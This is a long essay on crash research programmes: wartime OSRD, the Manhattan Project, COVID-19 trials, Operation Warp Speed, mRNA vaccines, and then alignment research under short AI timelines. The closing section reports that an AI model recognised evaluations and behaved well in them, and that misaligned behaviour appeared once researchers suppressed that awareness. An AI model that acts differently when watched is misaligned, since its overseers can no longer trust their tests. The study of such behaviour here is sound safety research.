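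Radar, OSRD's largest programme, fits Conant's description. Physicists understood much of the basic science before the war, and in 1940 Britain shared the cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful microwaves. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000. They improved the technology step by step, and by 1943 much of their work had shifted to engineering, production and deployment.

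OSRD searched more widely when existing methods were inadequate. Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all US supplies of quinine, the standard malaria treatment. OSRD's medical committee supported research on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. This search produced chloroquine, which transformed malaria treatment after the war but came too late for wartime use. Soldiers instead took atabrine, a German drug already sold before the war, after researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective.

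The penicillin programme ended in a similar way. OSRD coordinated research on synthesising the drug, while other agencies and companies worked on increasing production from mould. Several leading companies were already working on synthesis, so OSRD gave out token contracts with no funding, mainly to help with patent licensing and the exchange of information. Some chemists promised a synthetic version within months, but none succeeded during the war. Meanwhile, monthly output from mould rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At about a million units per patient, that was enough to treat about 425 people in the first month and nearly 650,000 in the last. The attempt at synthesis may even have slowed this growth, because companies reportedly hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make obsolete. The chemists' findings did help others develop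 semi-synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

OSRD's contracts were short, often six months. Short contracts discourage exploration in Manso's model, but OSRD had an informal understanding with its contractors that it would extend a contract if the work was going well. It also stated the objective only in general terms and left the scientists free to explore different solutions, although the military helped decide which problems they worked on.

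### Five routes to the material for a bomb

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. A bomb needs a material that sustains this chain reaction. One candidate was uranium-235, but it makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest relies on a tiny difference in mass. The other was plutonium, which scientists had discovered in 1941. Making it in quantity required a nuclear reactor, which nobody had yet built.

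OSRD's leaders at first disagreed about whether fission research was worth funding. They consulted an independent committee of physicists, which recommended a much stronger effort but warned that useful results would probably take years. Even then, the programme cost only a few hundred thousand dollars until further results persuaded Bush to take the matter to Roosevelt in October 1941.

By May 1942 there were five leading methods. Three separated uranium, using centrifuges, gaseous diffusion or electromagnets, and two made plutonium, in reactors that used either graphite or heavy water. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes Conant's argument for keeping them all. The methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could easily separate them by six months or a year, so dropping some of them at that point might mean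 "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

The scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five methods of making bomb material before they had proved any of them. In December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, in a reactor that would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had abandoned centrifuges by the spring of 1943 and dropped heavy water soon after. In May 1943 it handed its fission research to the Manhattan Project, the army programme to build the bomb.

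General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb required. He expected an error of perhaps 25% or 50%, but they told him their estimate was correct within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He went ahead with the production plants anyway, reasoning that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both.

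By the spring of 1944, neither of the remaining methods had enriched uranium enough. The project had rejected another method, thermal diffusion, at the start, but the physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop it for the navy. In June, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich the uranium slightly before feeding it into the other plants. Groves gave an engineering company 90 days to build 21 copies of the navy's experimental plant.

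The managers eventually ran the three methods in sequence: thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. They could do this because every process produced the same substance at a different level of enrichment. Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel approaches had missed this possibility because they assumed a manager would choose one option from a list fixed at the start. Having more than one funder also helped. The Manhattan Project had not kept thermal diffusion in reserve, and could add it quickly only because the navy had kept developing it.

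### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos began in 1943 with three bomb designs. The first priority was a gun that fired one piece of material into another, a design that drew on long experience with conventional weapons. Most of the effort went into a plutonium gun, since adapting it for uranium would need only minor changes. As a backup, Oppenheimer assigned a small group to implosion, in which explosives surround a plutonium core and crush it inwards. An even smaller group studied the "Super", a fusion bomb that he and his colleagues did not expect to finish during the war.

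The first plutonium from a reactor arrived in April 1944. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which scientists had made in a particle accelerator. At that rate, a chain reaction would begin before the gun brought the two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle. Further measurements gave the same result, and by July the project's leaders had concluded that a plutonium gun would never work. They had no bomb design that could use the plutonium, and too little enriched uranium for the gun.

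Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. The core had to collapse with perfect symmetry, which nobody had achieved, and much of the work was in hydrodynamics, which nuclear physicists knew less well. But a small group had already studied implosion for more than a year, helped by suggestions from the mathematician John von Neumann. The laboratory settled the design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

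Los Alamos therefore moved most of its people to a less proven method when time was shortest. As in the worked example, a laboratory gives up little by exploring once its current method yields nothing. The move also sacrificed less than it might seem, because the uranium gun was by then mainly an engineering problem and no longer needed most of the staff. Even so, Oppenheimer kept open the option of returning to the plutonium gun. He told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to do so without losing more than a month.

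Long-term theoretical work on the Super continued throughout the project. Lenfle attributes this partly to the physicist Edward Teller's obsession with it, so it is hard to tell how much deliberate policy, rather than Teller's persistence, protected the research.

### When parallel approaches make sense

Richard Nelson used the bomb project as an example in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a study for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He tried to work out how many competing projects a funder should support. According to Lenfle, Nelson thought parallel approaches were most suitable when people know too little to choose one method with confidence and have too little time to try the methods in turn. Nelson added in a footnote that if time is not of major importance, more background research should come before any attempt at development.

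A simple calculation shows why both conditions matter. If each of n independent attempts has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that each attempt takes two years and has a 30% chance of success. In the last column of the table below, the attempts are no longer independent. There is a 50% chance that a common obstacle defeats every attempt, and without that obstacle each attempt has a 60% chance of success, so a single attempt still succeeds 30% of the time.

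| Attempts | Chance of success if independent | Added by the last attempt | Chance of success with a common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 7 points | 49% |

A team with six years could make three independent attempts one after another and have the same 66% chance of success as a team that ran all three at once. It would also save money, because by stopping at the first success it would pay for about 2.2 attempts on average instead of three. A team with only two years has time for just one attempt if it runs them one at a time, so it can raise its chance of success above the 30% of a single attempt only by running several at once.

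If two years of background research would raise each attempt's chance of success to 50%, a team with six years could do the research and then make two attempts in turn, for a 75% chance of success, compared with 66% for three attempts without the research. With four years, research followed by one attempt gives 50%, compared with 51% for two attempts without it. With less than four years, the research would leave too little time for an attempt. Nelson's advice therefore changes with the time available, even if the research is equally informative in every case.

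Researchers at RAND concluded that the value of further attempts drops quickly after three or four. The right number also depends on how much success is worth. In the independent case above, if success is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, a fourth attempt is just worth making and a fifth is not. If success is worth a hundred times the cost, ten attempts are worthwhile. The project's five routes to a bomb material therefore reflected how much the government wanted a bomb, as well as how little time it thought it had. With the same urgency but without the money, the managers might have had to pick one method.

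The five routes were also not fully independent. Until the Chicago experiment, all of them relied on a controlled or explosive chain reaction that nobody had produced. Both types of reactor would have made plutonium, so having two could not protect the project when the plutonium gun failed. The project could still use plutonium because implosion replaced the gun.

In their study of synthetic fuels, *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin object that a "crash program" mentality leads governments to ask the wrong questions about large research projects. They argue that funders should decide in stages as information arrives, rather than make a single choice at the outset. Nelson would have agreed with much of this, since he wanted managers to start several projects while they were cheap and drop some as estimates improved. The Manhattan Project did drop some of its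 options, but it also built full-scale plants before anyone knew whether they would work. That was defensible when a few months seemed to matter more than the cost of a useless factory, but few peacetime projects can justify it.

### What the war displaced

In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, a July 1945 report to the president, Bush (1945) wrote that American scientists had been "living on our fat". The war had diverted them from fundamental problems to many relatively narrow projects. A committee that advised him called much of the wartime success "unhealthy" because it had disrupted or completely displaced the basic research on which later applications depend. The committee also stated as a general law that, under pressure for immediate results, applied research invariably drives out pure research unless deliberate policies protect it.

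The report contains no direct measure of how much basic research stopped, and its closest figures are for spending. Universities spent $28 million on research in 1938, and OSRD alone placed $90 million of research with them in 1943–44. Before the war, about 70% of research spending by universities and endowed institutes went to basic work. If OSRD's money had all gone to applied work on top of the universities' pre-war research, the basic share would have fallen to about 17% without any basic project closing.

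Some projects surely closed or slowed down, since so many leading scientists had moved to war work, but the funding figures cannot show how many. A smaller share of effort for exploration supports the claim that deadlines favour exploitation, but it does not prove that total exploration fell, because the research budget also grew. By Bush's figures, federal research spending rose from $69 million in 1940 to $720 million in 1944.

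Bush estimated that the war had prevented about 150,000 students from earning bachelor's degrees in science and technology, and that by 1955 the shortfall in advanced degrees would reach about 17,000. Students starting university in 1945 would not finish graduate training before 1951, so the loss would affect research long after the war. The main cause was conscription, however. The armed forces took nearly all physically fit graduate students who were not doing war research, and Bush thought that they had taken too many. A research deadline without a draft would not necessarily have the same effect, although laboratories in a hurry may still prefer experienced staff to students.

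Secrecy also restricted the exchange of ideas. Bush acknowledged that groups had worked with little knowledge of what others were doing, and that scientists had often made the same discoveries independently. Gross and Sampat report in *Crisis Innovation* (2022) that at the height of the war, the government's secrecy orders covered more than half of the patents in some sensitive fields, and 90% in some cases. Gross found that the orders drove companies that were not government suppliers away from the affected subjects and impeded inventions that would have built on the secret ones.

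Medical researchers were more open and published several hundred articles on their wartime results. Los Alamos tried to limit the damage from secrecy by holding a weekly colloquium for all its scientists. Like the loss of students, the secrecy came mainly from fighting an enemy, not from lack of time. A government facing an urgent problem without an enemy would have much less reason to hide results.

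Bush also had reasons to emphasise the damage, because he was arguing for a new agency to fund basic research. He and other advisers had drafted the letter in which Roosevelt asked for his report. According to Gross and Sampat's study of OSRD, they were trying to counter a senator's rival plans for peacetime science. The estimates of lost degrees might still be sound, because conscription plainly interrupted many people's studies, but the "perverse law" about applied research is an informed opinion from people who were promoting a policy. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (2021), Gross and Sampat still list the harm that crises do to neglected fields as an open question.

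### Where invention went afterwards

OSRD's effects on invention lasted well beyond the war. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, used data on all OSRD-funded inventions to study where Americans invented and what they invented. Ten states had received about 90% of the money. In the counties and fields where OSRD had spent the most, patenting surged during the war, fell back to its pre-war level afterwards, and later began a long period of growth, according to NBER's summary of the findings, *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*. By 1970, US patenting in the technologies that OSRD had supported was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France.

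The growth mostly occurred in counties that had already patented heavily in the same fields before the war. OSRD had deliberately chosen institutions that could start quickly, so some of these places would probably have done well without it. The return to pre-war levels after 1945 makes it less likely that they were already on a steady upward path, but leaves room for other causes, such as Cold War military spending. Gross and Sampat have preliminary evidence against the spending explanation, since the long-run effects were no larger in places with more government-funded patents after the war. They think that companies and skilled people attracted others to the same areas in a self-sustaining process.

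These results suggest that applied research under a deadline can add to knowledge as well as use it up. The MIT radar laboratory trained people, created technical knowledge and gave the new electronics industry an early customer in the military. A wartime project could therefore be exploitation for its physicists and still open a new field for industry. Wartime choices also had a lasting influence on which fields advanced. Patents cannot show what the same scientists would have discovered if they had kept working on their earlier questions, and much basic research never leads to a patent.

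### The programmes people remember

The Manhattan Project became a model for later crash programmes, including Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines. But one project's success is weak evidence of how often its methods work. In the table above, all five attempts fail 17% of the time if they are independent, and about half the time if they share an obstacle. If historians mostly studied the cases where something worked, parallel approaches would look much more reliable than they are.

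Gross and Sampat (2021) ask whether there are failed crisis programmes to learn from. OSRD had some partial failures, including synthetic penicillin and the delayed arrival of chloroquine, and the bomb project abandoned two of its five routes. These examples are useful because they arose in the same agency, under the same pressure, as the successes. But they come from a country that won the war, and historians know of many of them only because they were part of programmes that succeeded overall. Much of the evidence about how OSRD operated comes from people who helped run it, so Gross and Sampat advise reading first-hand accounts cautiously.

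The study of post-war patents has less of this problem, since it covers all of OSRD's funded inventions, famous or not. But it measures what happened to technology over the following decades, not how often a contract solved its military problem. A fairer test of crash programmes would include every contract, even those that produced no invention, and compare the urgent projects with others that had similar budgets but more time.

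Nelson later questioned the Manhattan Project as a general model. In 2010 he, Mowery and Martin argued that it was a poor guide to research on climate change because the bomb had a single government customer and a specific technical goal. Its lessons about exploration are limited in the same way. Groves and Oppenheimer could compare five ways of making bomb material because everyone agreed on what the material had to do. Scientists who do not yet know what a solution would look like cannot simply fund a list of candidates. They may need the background research that Nelson recommended when time is plentiful, even under a deadline.

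## Crash research in the COVID-19 pandemic

The response to COVID-19 left a fuller record than the wartime crash programmes did, because researchers list clinical trials in public registries, often before they know the results. The registries therefore include trials that failed, duplicated one another or never reported results.

Scientists turned to the new disease quickly. Chinese researchers posted the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Within 100 days, scientists had planned almost 700 trials with almost 400,000 participants, according to *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. By comparison, the main US registry normally gains 250 to 342 HIV trials in a year. In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, Gross and Sampat (2021) counted more than 130,000 academic articles on COVID-19 by April 2021. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021)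 surveyed US and European research leaders for *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, and about a third said they had worked on the disease in 2020.

Much of this happened without central direction. The NIH did try to speed things up by prioritizing one-year supplements to existing grants. These supplements needed no peer review, so they got money out fast, but only to people the NIH already funded.

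### The pivot penalty

Many of these scientists were working outside their usual subjects. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied what happens when researchers do this, using about 26 million papers and 1.7 million patents. They compared the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same researcher's earlier work:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

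Here a and b list how often each journal appears in the new references and the old ones. The score is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if the two sets of references have no journal in common. If a scientist's earlier references were split equally between a cardiology journal and a genetics journal, a new paper that cites the cardiology journal and a virology journal equally would score 0.5. For patents, the score uses technology classes instead of journals.

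The impact of papers fell steeply as researchers moved further from their earlier work. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of the most distant papers. The penalty for pivoting held across fields, career stages and types of funding, and it had grown over five decades. Larger pivots were also less likely to lead to a published paper.

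People may change subject because their old work is going badly, which would produce the same pattern even if moving did no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at unexpected events, including the pandemic, that pushed researchers out of a subject or pulled them into a new one, and the penalty remained. COVID-19 papers were cited unusually often because of their subject, but those by authors who had moved furthest again had the least impact. A reviewer for The Unjournal raised the timing of rewards as another possible explanation. For example, a scientist's first paper in a new subject might be the weakest of a series that later does well.

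Citations are a poor measure of the value of an emergency response. They reflect other scientists' attention, but the work was meant to prevent illness and death. A trial that persuades doctors to stop using a useless drug can do great good with a single paper. A flawed paper can collect citations from people who believe it, and Gross and Sampat report that later work often overlooked retractions of COVID-19 papers. The share of papers in the top 5% also doesn't capture modest contributions that nobody else was free to make, such as a competent local study of infections in schools.

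Still, the penalty suggests a limit on how much newcomers can contribute quickly. If expertise takes years to build, a field that suddenly gains thousands of researchers will not gain a proportionate amount of expert work. Funders therefore have a reason to pair newcomers with specialists, but the result doesn't show that the newcomers should have stayed away.

### Fast papers and weak evidence

Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, matched 539 early clinical papers on COVID-19 with papers of the same design that the same journals had published the year before. Journals accepted the COVID-19 papers in a median of 13 days, compared with 110 for the others. The COVID-19 papers also scored lower on standard checklists of research methods. Case series, which describe a group of patients without a comparison group, averaged 3.3 out of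 5, compared with 4.3 for the earlier ones. In four leading medical journals, *Following the science?* rated 33% of COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, compared with 73% of other papers.

Some of the difference in scores was unavoidable, because nobody could have followed patients for a year when the disease was five months old. One item on the case-series checklist is whether researchers followed their patients for long enough. Of the COVID-19 papers, 57% met it, compared with 97% of the earlier papers, and this gap accounts for about two-fifths of the difference in average scores. The rest of the difference is more likely to reflect hurried work or reviewing. Among case series and cohort studies, the COVID-19 papers that journals accepted fastest scored lower than the rest.

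Almost all of these papers were observational, and only six of the 686 that Jung and colleagues assessed were randomised trials. The trials that researchers were registering at the time looked better. Smith, DeVito and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*, compared drug trials for COVID-19 with two samples of trials from before the pandemic:

| | COVID-19 | Any condition, 2019 | Similar conditions, 2016–2019 |
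|---|---|---|---|
| Had a control group | 87% | 75% | 88% |
| Assigned patients at random | 82% | 70% | 83% |
| Blinded anyone to the treatment | 45% | 46% | 61% |
| Median planned size | 100 | 80 | 120 |

COVID-19 trials used control groups and randomisation more often than trials in the general sample. Compared with trials of similar conditions, such as pneumonia and influenza, they were clearly worse only on blinding (concealing who received which treatment), but after adjustment for features such as phase and sponsor, they were also worse on control groups and randomisation. Smith and colleagues called their findings inconclusive. Registrations describe what researchers planned, so a trial that looked sound in a registry could still go badly. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that urgency led researchers to abandon good trial design altogether.

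### Many small trials of the same drugs

The median COVID-19 trial was far too small to show whether a drug saved lives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each of two groups:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a quarter of patients die without a drug and a fifth die with it, a trial needs about 1,100 patients in each group to detect the benefit reliably. With 50 in each group, the chance of detecting it is only about 9%. Twenty-two trials of 100 patients would together include enough people, but someone would have to combine the results, which is possible only if the trials measure and report the same outcomes.

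Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine*, followed up 357 trials of three treatments: corticosteroids, vitamin D and hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug that early reports promoted. More than half tested hydroxychloroquine. Of the trials that stated a target size, 44% planned to recruit 100 patients or fewer. By October 2022, 70% of the 357 trials had no public results. Researchers registered eight hydroxychloroquine trials after a major review in February 2021 concluded that the drug had little or no effect on deaths and that further trials should stop.

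Running many trials of the same drug also produces false positives. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* counted 143 studies of hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine in one registry. If 143 trials test a drug that does nothing, on average between three and four will show a significant benefit by luck, and there is about a 97% chance that at least one will. Doctors who read only a positive trial may start using the drug.

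*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas et al., 2022) examined 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. A trial counted as informative if it did not repeat an earlier one, met a standard of design and recruited its patients roughly on schedule. Of the 194 trials that could be judged on all three criteria, 30% met all three.

That percentage depends on some debatable choices. Only 4% of trials duplicated an earlier one exactly, but 82% resembled an earlier trial in treatment, phase and type of patient. The design standard required double-blinding, and 110 of the 118 trials that failed it were not double-blind. Blinding matters less when the outcome is death, which is hard to misjudge, so some of these trials may have been useful. On the other hand, the standard did not require the planned number of patients to be large enough.

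Trials also competed for patients. Recruitment was on track in 70% of trials with a site in the United States and 82% of those without one. Hutchinson and colleagues think the difference may reflect competition within a fragmented health system. Other trials ran short of patients because local outbreaks subsided. A trial of the antiviral remdesivir in Wuhan stopped for this reason after recruiting 237 of its planned 453 patients, and its results were inconclusive.

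### The RECOVERY trial

British researchers organised their largest treatment trial, RECOVERY, as a platform trial, in which several treatments share one set of procedures and one control group, and researchers can drop treatments or add new ones as results come in. It began by comparing usual care with four existing drugs, including hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone, a cheap steroid.

RECOVERY's designers wrote the protocol in two days and recruited the first patient nine days later, according to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*. They worked this fast by adapting ISIS-2, a large heart-attack trial from the 1980s. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that ISIS-2 had shown that busy hospitals could take part if enrolling a patient took very little work. RECOVERY copied this approach, with simple entry rules and no blinding, so it would have failed Hutchinson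 and colleagues' design standard.

Sharing a control group saved time and reduced the number of patients needed. RECOVERY's control group was twice the size of each treatment group, so testing four drugs on 1,000 patients each would take 6,000 patients, compared with 12,000 for four separate trials with control groups of the same size.

By 8 June 2020 the RECOVERY trial had enrolled 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. That month it showed that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients and that dexamethasone did, according to the University of Oxford's *Drug Trials*. Dexamethasone reduced deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator. The trial's start-up funding was £2.1 million, according to *The RECOVERY trial* by UKRI, one of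 its public funders.

Doctors acted on the dexamethasone result. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) describes data from 720 sites in 49 countries. Early in the pandemic, about 25–30% of patients who needed oxygen received dexamethasone, and by May 2021 about 70% were receiving some corticosteroid. Glasziou and colleagues estimate the number of lives saved at between half a million and two million, a wide range partly because nobody knows how many patients would have received steroids anyway.

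RECOVERY deserves less credit for the decline of hydroxychloroquine. Use in US hospitals had already fallen from almost 50% of COVID-19 patients in March to about 7% in May, when the World Health Organization suspended testing of the drug in its own trial. Doctors also did not always follow the results of large trials, and US hospitals kept increasing their use of remdesivir after the same trial found that it did not reduce deaths.

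The RECOVERY trial website lists results for at least 15 treatments. By February 2022, Australia's national taskforce on COVID-19 evidence was advising against six of them. A platform trial like RECOVERY suits exploration under pressure because little is lost when a treatment fails, and staff and hospitals can move on to the next one. It works best when the treatments already exist and researchers can judge them by the same outcome, which in RECOVERY was survival after 28 days.

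### Urgency and poor coordination

Urgency alone cannot explain why so many trials were too small to be useful, because RECOVERY's researchers faced the same emergency as those who ran trials of 100 patients. Small trials were also normal before the pandemic, when the median trial in Smith and colleagues' general sample had 80 patients. Even without a deadline, a hospital doctor who wants to lead a trial has reasons to start one locally instead of joining someone else's.

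Gross and Sampat argue that the United States lacked a body to look for gaps in the research and prevent duplication. The medical committee of the wartime research office had done this, even dividing patients and scarce penicillin among investigators. In the pandemic, only about 1% of more than 8,000 recorded randomised trials were platform or similar adaptive trials. Glasziou and colleagues report that six large platforms nevertheless recruited about 135,000 people.

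Urgency probably caused the rapid acceptance of papers, the short follow-up and some of the missing blinding. It also explains the early preference for existing drugs. With little time, an option that takes weeks to test is worth trying when one that takes years is not, as in the worked example of a researcher testing a new line. A burst of hydroxychloroquine trials in March 2020 was therefore reasonable. Registering more of them in 2021, after large trials had settled the question, was a failure to coordinate.

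The two causes also interact. In ordinary times, researchers can reach an answer by combining small trials over several years, but during an epidemic, patients die in the meantime. Coordination is also hard to set up quickly. RECOVERY relied on an old protocol and on the National Health Service, which runs hospitals across the UK. A country without a national health system might not have managed the same trial even with the same determination, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of coordination.

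### Projects that never began

The pandemic also affected scientists who did not work on it. Gao and colleagues surveyed research leaders in April 2020 and again in January 2021, and received 6,982 responses in total. By the second survey, working hours had nearly recovered, but the share of scientists who started no new projects had risen from 9% in 2019 to 27% in 2020.

Among scientists who did no COVID-19 research, new publications fell by 9%, submissions by 15% and new projects by 36%, a loss of about one project each from a normal total of about three. Many seem to have kept publishing by writing up existing results or reviving old data. The share of co-author pairs who had not worked together before fell by about 5% in papers on other subjects but rose by about 40% in COVID-19 papers.

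A shorter time horizon is unlikely to have caused the fall in new projects, an apparent shift from exploration to exploitation. A historian or a physicist had as many years left to use a result as before, but had lost meetings, access to facilities and, in many cases, childcare. The fall was greatest among women and parents of young children. It was similar across nearly all fields, which suggests a cause that most scientists shared, such as the loss of face-to-face contact. Scientists who worked on COVID-19, and so felt the urgency most directly, started about as many new projects as before. That count does not measure how adventurous the projects were, and some presumably replaced work on other subjects.

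Gao and colleagues relied on volunteers' own reports, and people may define a "new project" differently. The effect on clinical trials was much smaller. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate by Agarwal and Gaule that launches of drug trials for other diseases fell by only 5%. Both figures could be right, because a drug that is ready for trial usually comes from a project that began years earlier. If fewer projects began in 2020, the loss to medicine might not appear in trial registries for a decade.

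### Operation Warp Speed

The US government coordinated work on vaccines far more closely than work on treatments. In a February 2020 memo, an adviser called for a vaccine "Manhattan Project" with "multiple shots on goal". That spring, the government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver hundreds of millions of doses by the end of the year.

Its managers looked for candidates that could enter trials in 2020 and that companies could manufacture quickly in large quantities. They chose from four types of vaccine and supported eight candidates. The six they announced publicly were of three types:

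| Type | How it works | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Gives cells temporary instructions for making a viral protein | Moderna; Pfizer and BioNTech |
| Viral vector | Uses a harmless virus to carry the instructions | AstraZeneca; Johnson & Johnson |
| Protein | Contains the viral protein itself, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response | Novavax; Sanofi and GSK |

This was a parallel approach, like the bomb project's five routes to its material. The government also paid for factories and doses before the trials had finished, accepting that it might have to throw some of them away. Companies normally wait for trial results before investing in production. Overlapping production with the trials saved time without shortening the trials.

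At the end of April 2020, a *New York Times* editorial predicted that a vaccine probably would not arrive soon, noting that the fastest one yet had taken four years. US regulators authorised two mRNA vaccines that December, 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. No company had ever brought an mRNA product to market, while protein vaccines were well established. A government that had backed only protein vaccines would have waited longer.

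The potential benefit easily justified several attempts. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion through 2021, or about $22 billion a day if spread evenly over two years. The main agency that funded Warp Speed had signed about $20 billion of vaccine contracts by April 2021. Some economists argued that it should have backed more candidates. But all six public candidates targeted the spike protein on the virus's surface, so if immunity to the spike had failed to protect people, all six would probably have failed.

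It is hard to say how much Warp Speed achieved. Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first, accepted a large advance order but no US government money for development. Companies in other countries also produced vaccines quickly. Guaranteed sales and early factories probably sped up the supply of doses more than the scientific result.

### The work behind the mRNA vaccines

Most of the exploration that made the mRNA vaccines possible was done before 2020. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions that cells use to make proteins. In 1990, researchers showed that injecting mRNA into mice could make their muscles produce a chosen protein. But the molecule broke down easily and synthetic versions caused inflammation, so few funders expected it to become a medicine.

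Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, applied repeatedly for grants to develop mRNA treatments and was turned down. In 1995 the university demoted her. In 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman reported that changing one of mRNA's chemical building blocks prevented much of the inflammation it caused. They shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2023. Other groups developed the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. Researchers studying an earlier coronavirus, MERS, found a way to hold the spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and both mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 used this method.

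The research behind mRNA vaccines could not have been started in January 2020 and finished by December. Gross and Sampat make the same point about vaccine technology in general, and compare it with the wartime agency's reliance on earlier basic research. Urgency moved mRNA from small trials to mass use, which is exploitation on an enormous scale. This was possible because a few people had kept exploring when there was no emergency.

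Karikó struggled to get funding for mRNA research mainly in its early stage, when the idea was least certain. Later, NIH-funded research contributed to Moderna's technology, and the company raised about $600 million when it first sold shares to the public in 2018. People also remember mRNA because it worked, whereas DNA vaccines, a related idea that researchers began testing in the early 1990s, had not produced an approved vaccine for humans by the start of the pandemic. Someone choosing between the two in 1995 could not have known which would matter in 2020, so a funder who wanted to be ready would have had to support both.

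## How alignment researchers have changed course as timelines shortened

Scientists had done the groundwork for the mRNA vaccines before anyone needed them, but alignment researchers have to decide how much groundwork they still have time for without knowing when they will need it. Some have changed direction. The best-documented case is a team at Google DeepMind, which explained its reasons at length.

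### How soon researchers expect powerful AI

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

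These views conflict less than the dates suggest. Christiano was describing a risk, not the most likely year, and an AI system could be dangerous without beating the best people in every office job. But the gap between the dates matters to anyone choosing a project. In the worked example, the two-year test is clearly worthwhile for a researcher working alone if 24 years remain, but not if only three do.

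METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, that length was about an hour. By November 2026, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it was up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a 2,000-hour working year in about 22 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software, however, so someone could accept the trend and still expect to wait until 2050 for AI that surpasses top professionals in law or management, where answers are harder to check.

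### DeepMind's change of direction

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Its most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a network fully, explaining in terms people can follow how it produces everything it does. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the interpretability team had moved away from this goal over the past year. The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. It judges its progress by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet.

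The team's main example came from another company, Anthropic, which found no misaligned behaviour when it tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, differed between a prompt resembling a test and one resembling ordinary use. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations while testing it again, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

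The researchers understood only roughly what was happening inside the model, but they had repaired a test that no longer worked. Their proxy task was to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and they eventually want to do the same with more capable models. But Google DeepMind warned that an intervention like this one can have side effects, so researchers need to check that they have removed the awareness of testing and not just made the model behave worse.

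### Disappointment with sparse autoencoders

The team had also spent much of 2024 on a method that disappointed it. Individual neurons, a network's basic computing units, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations, x, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

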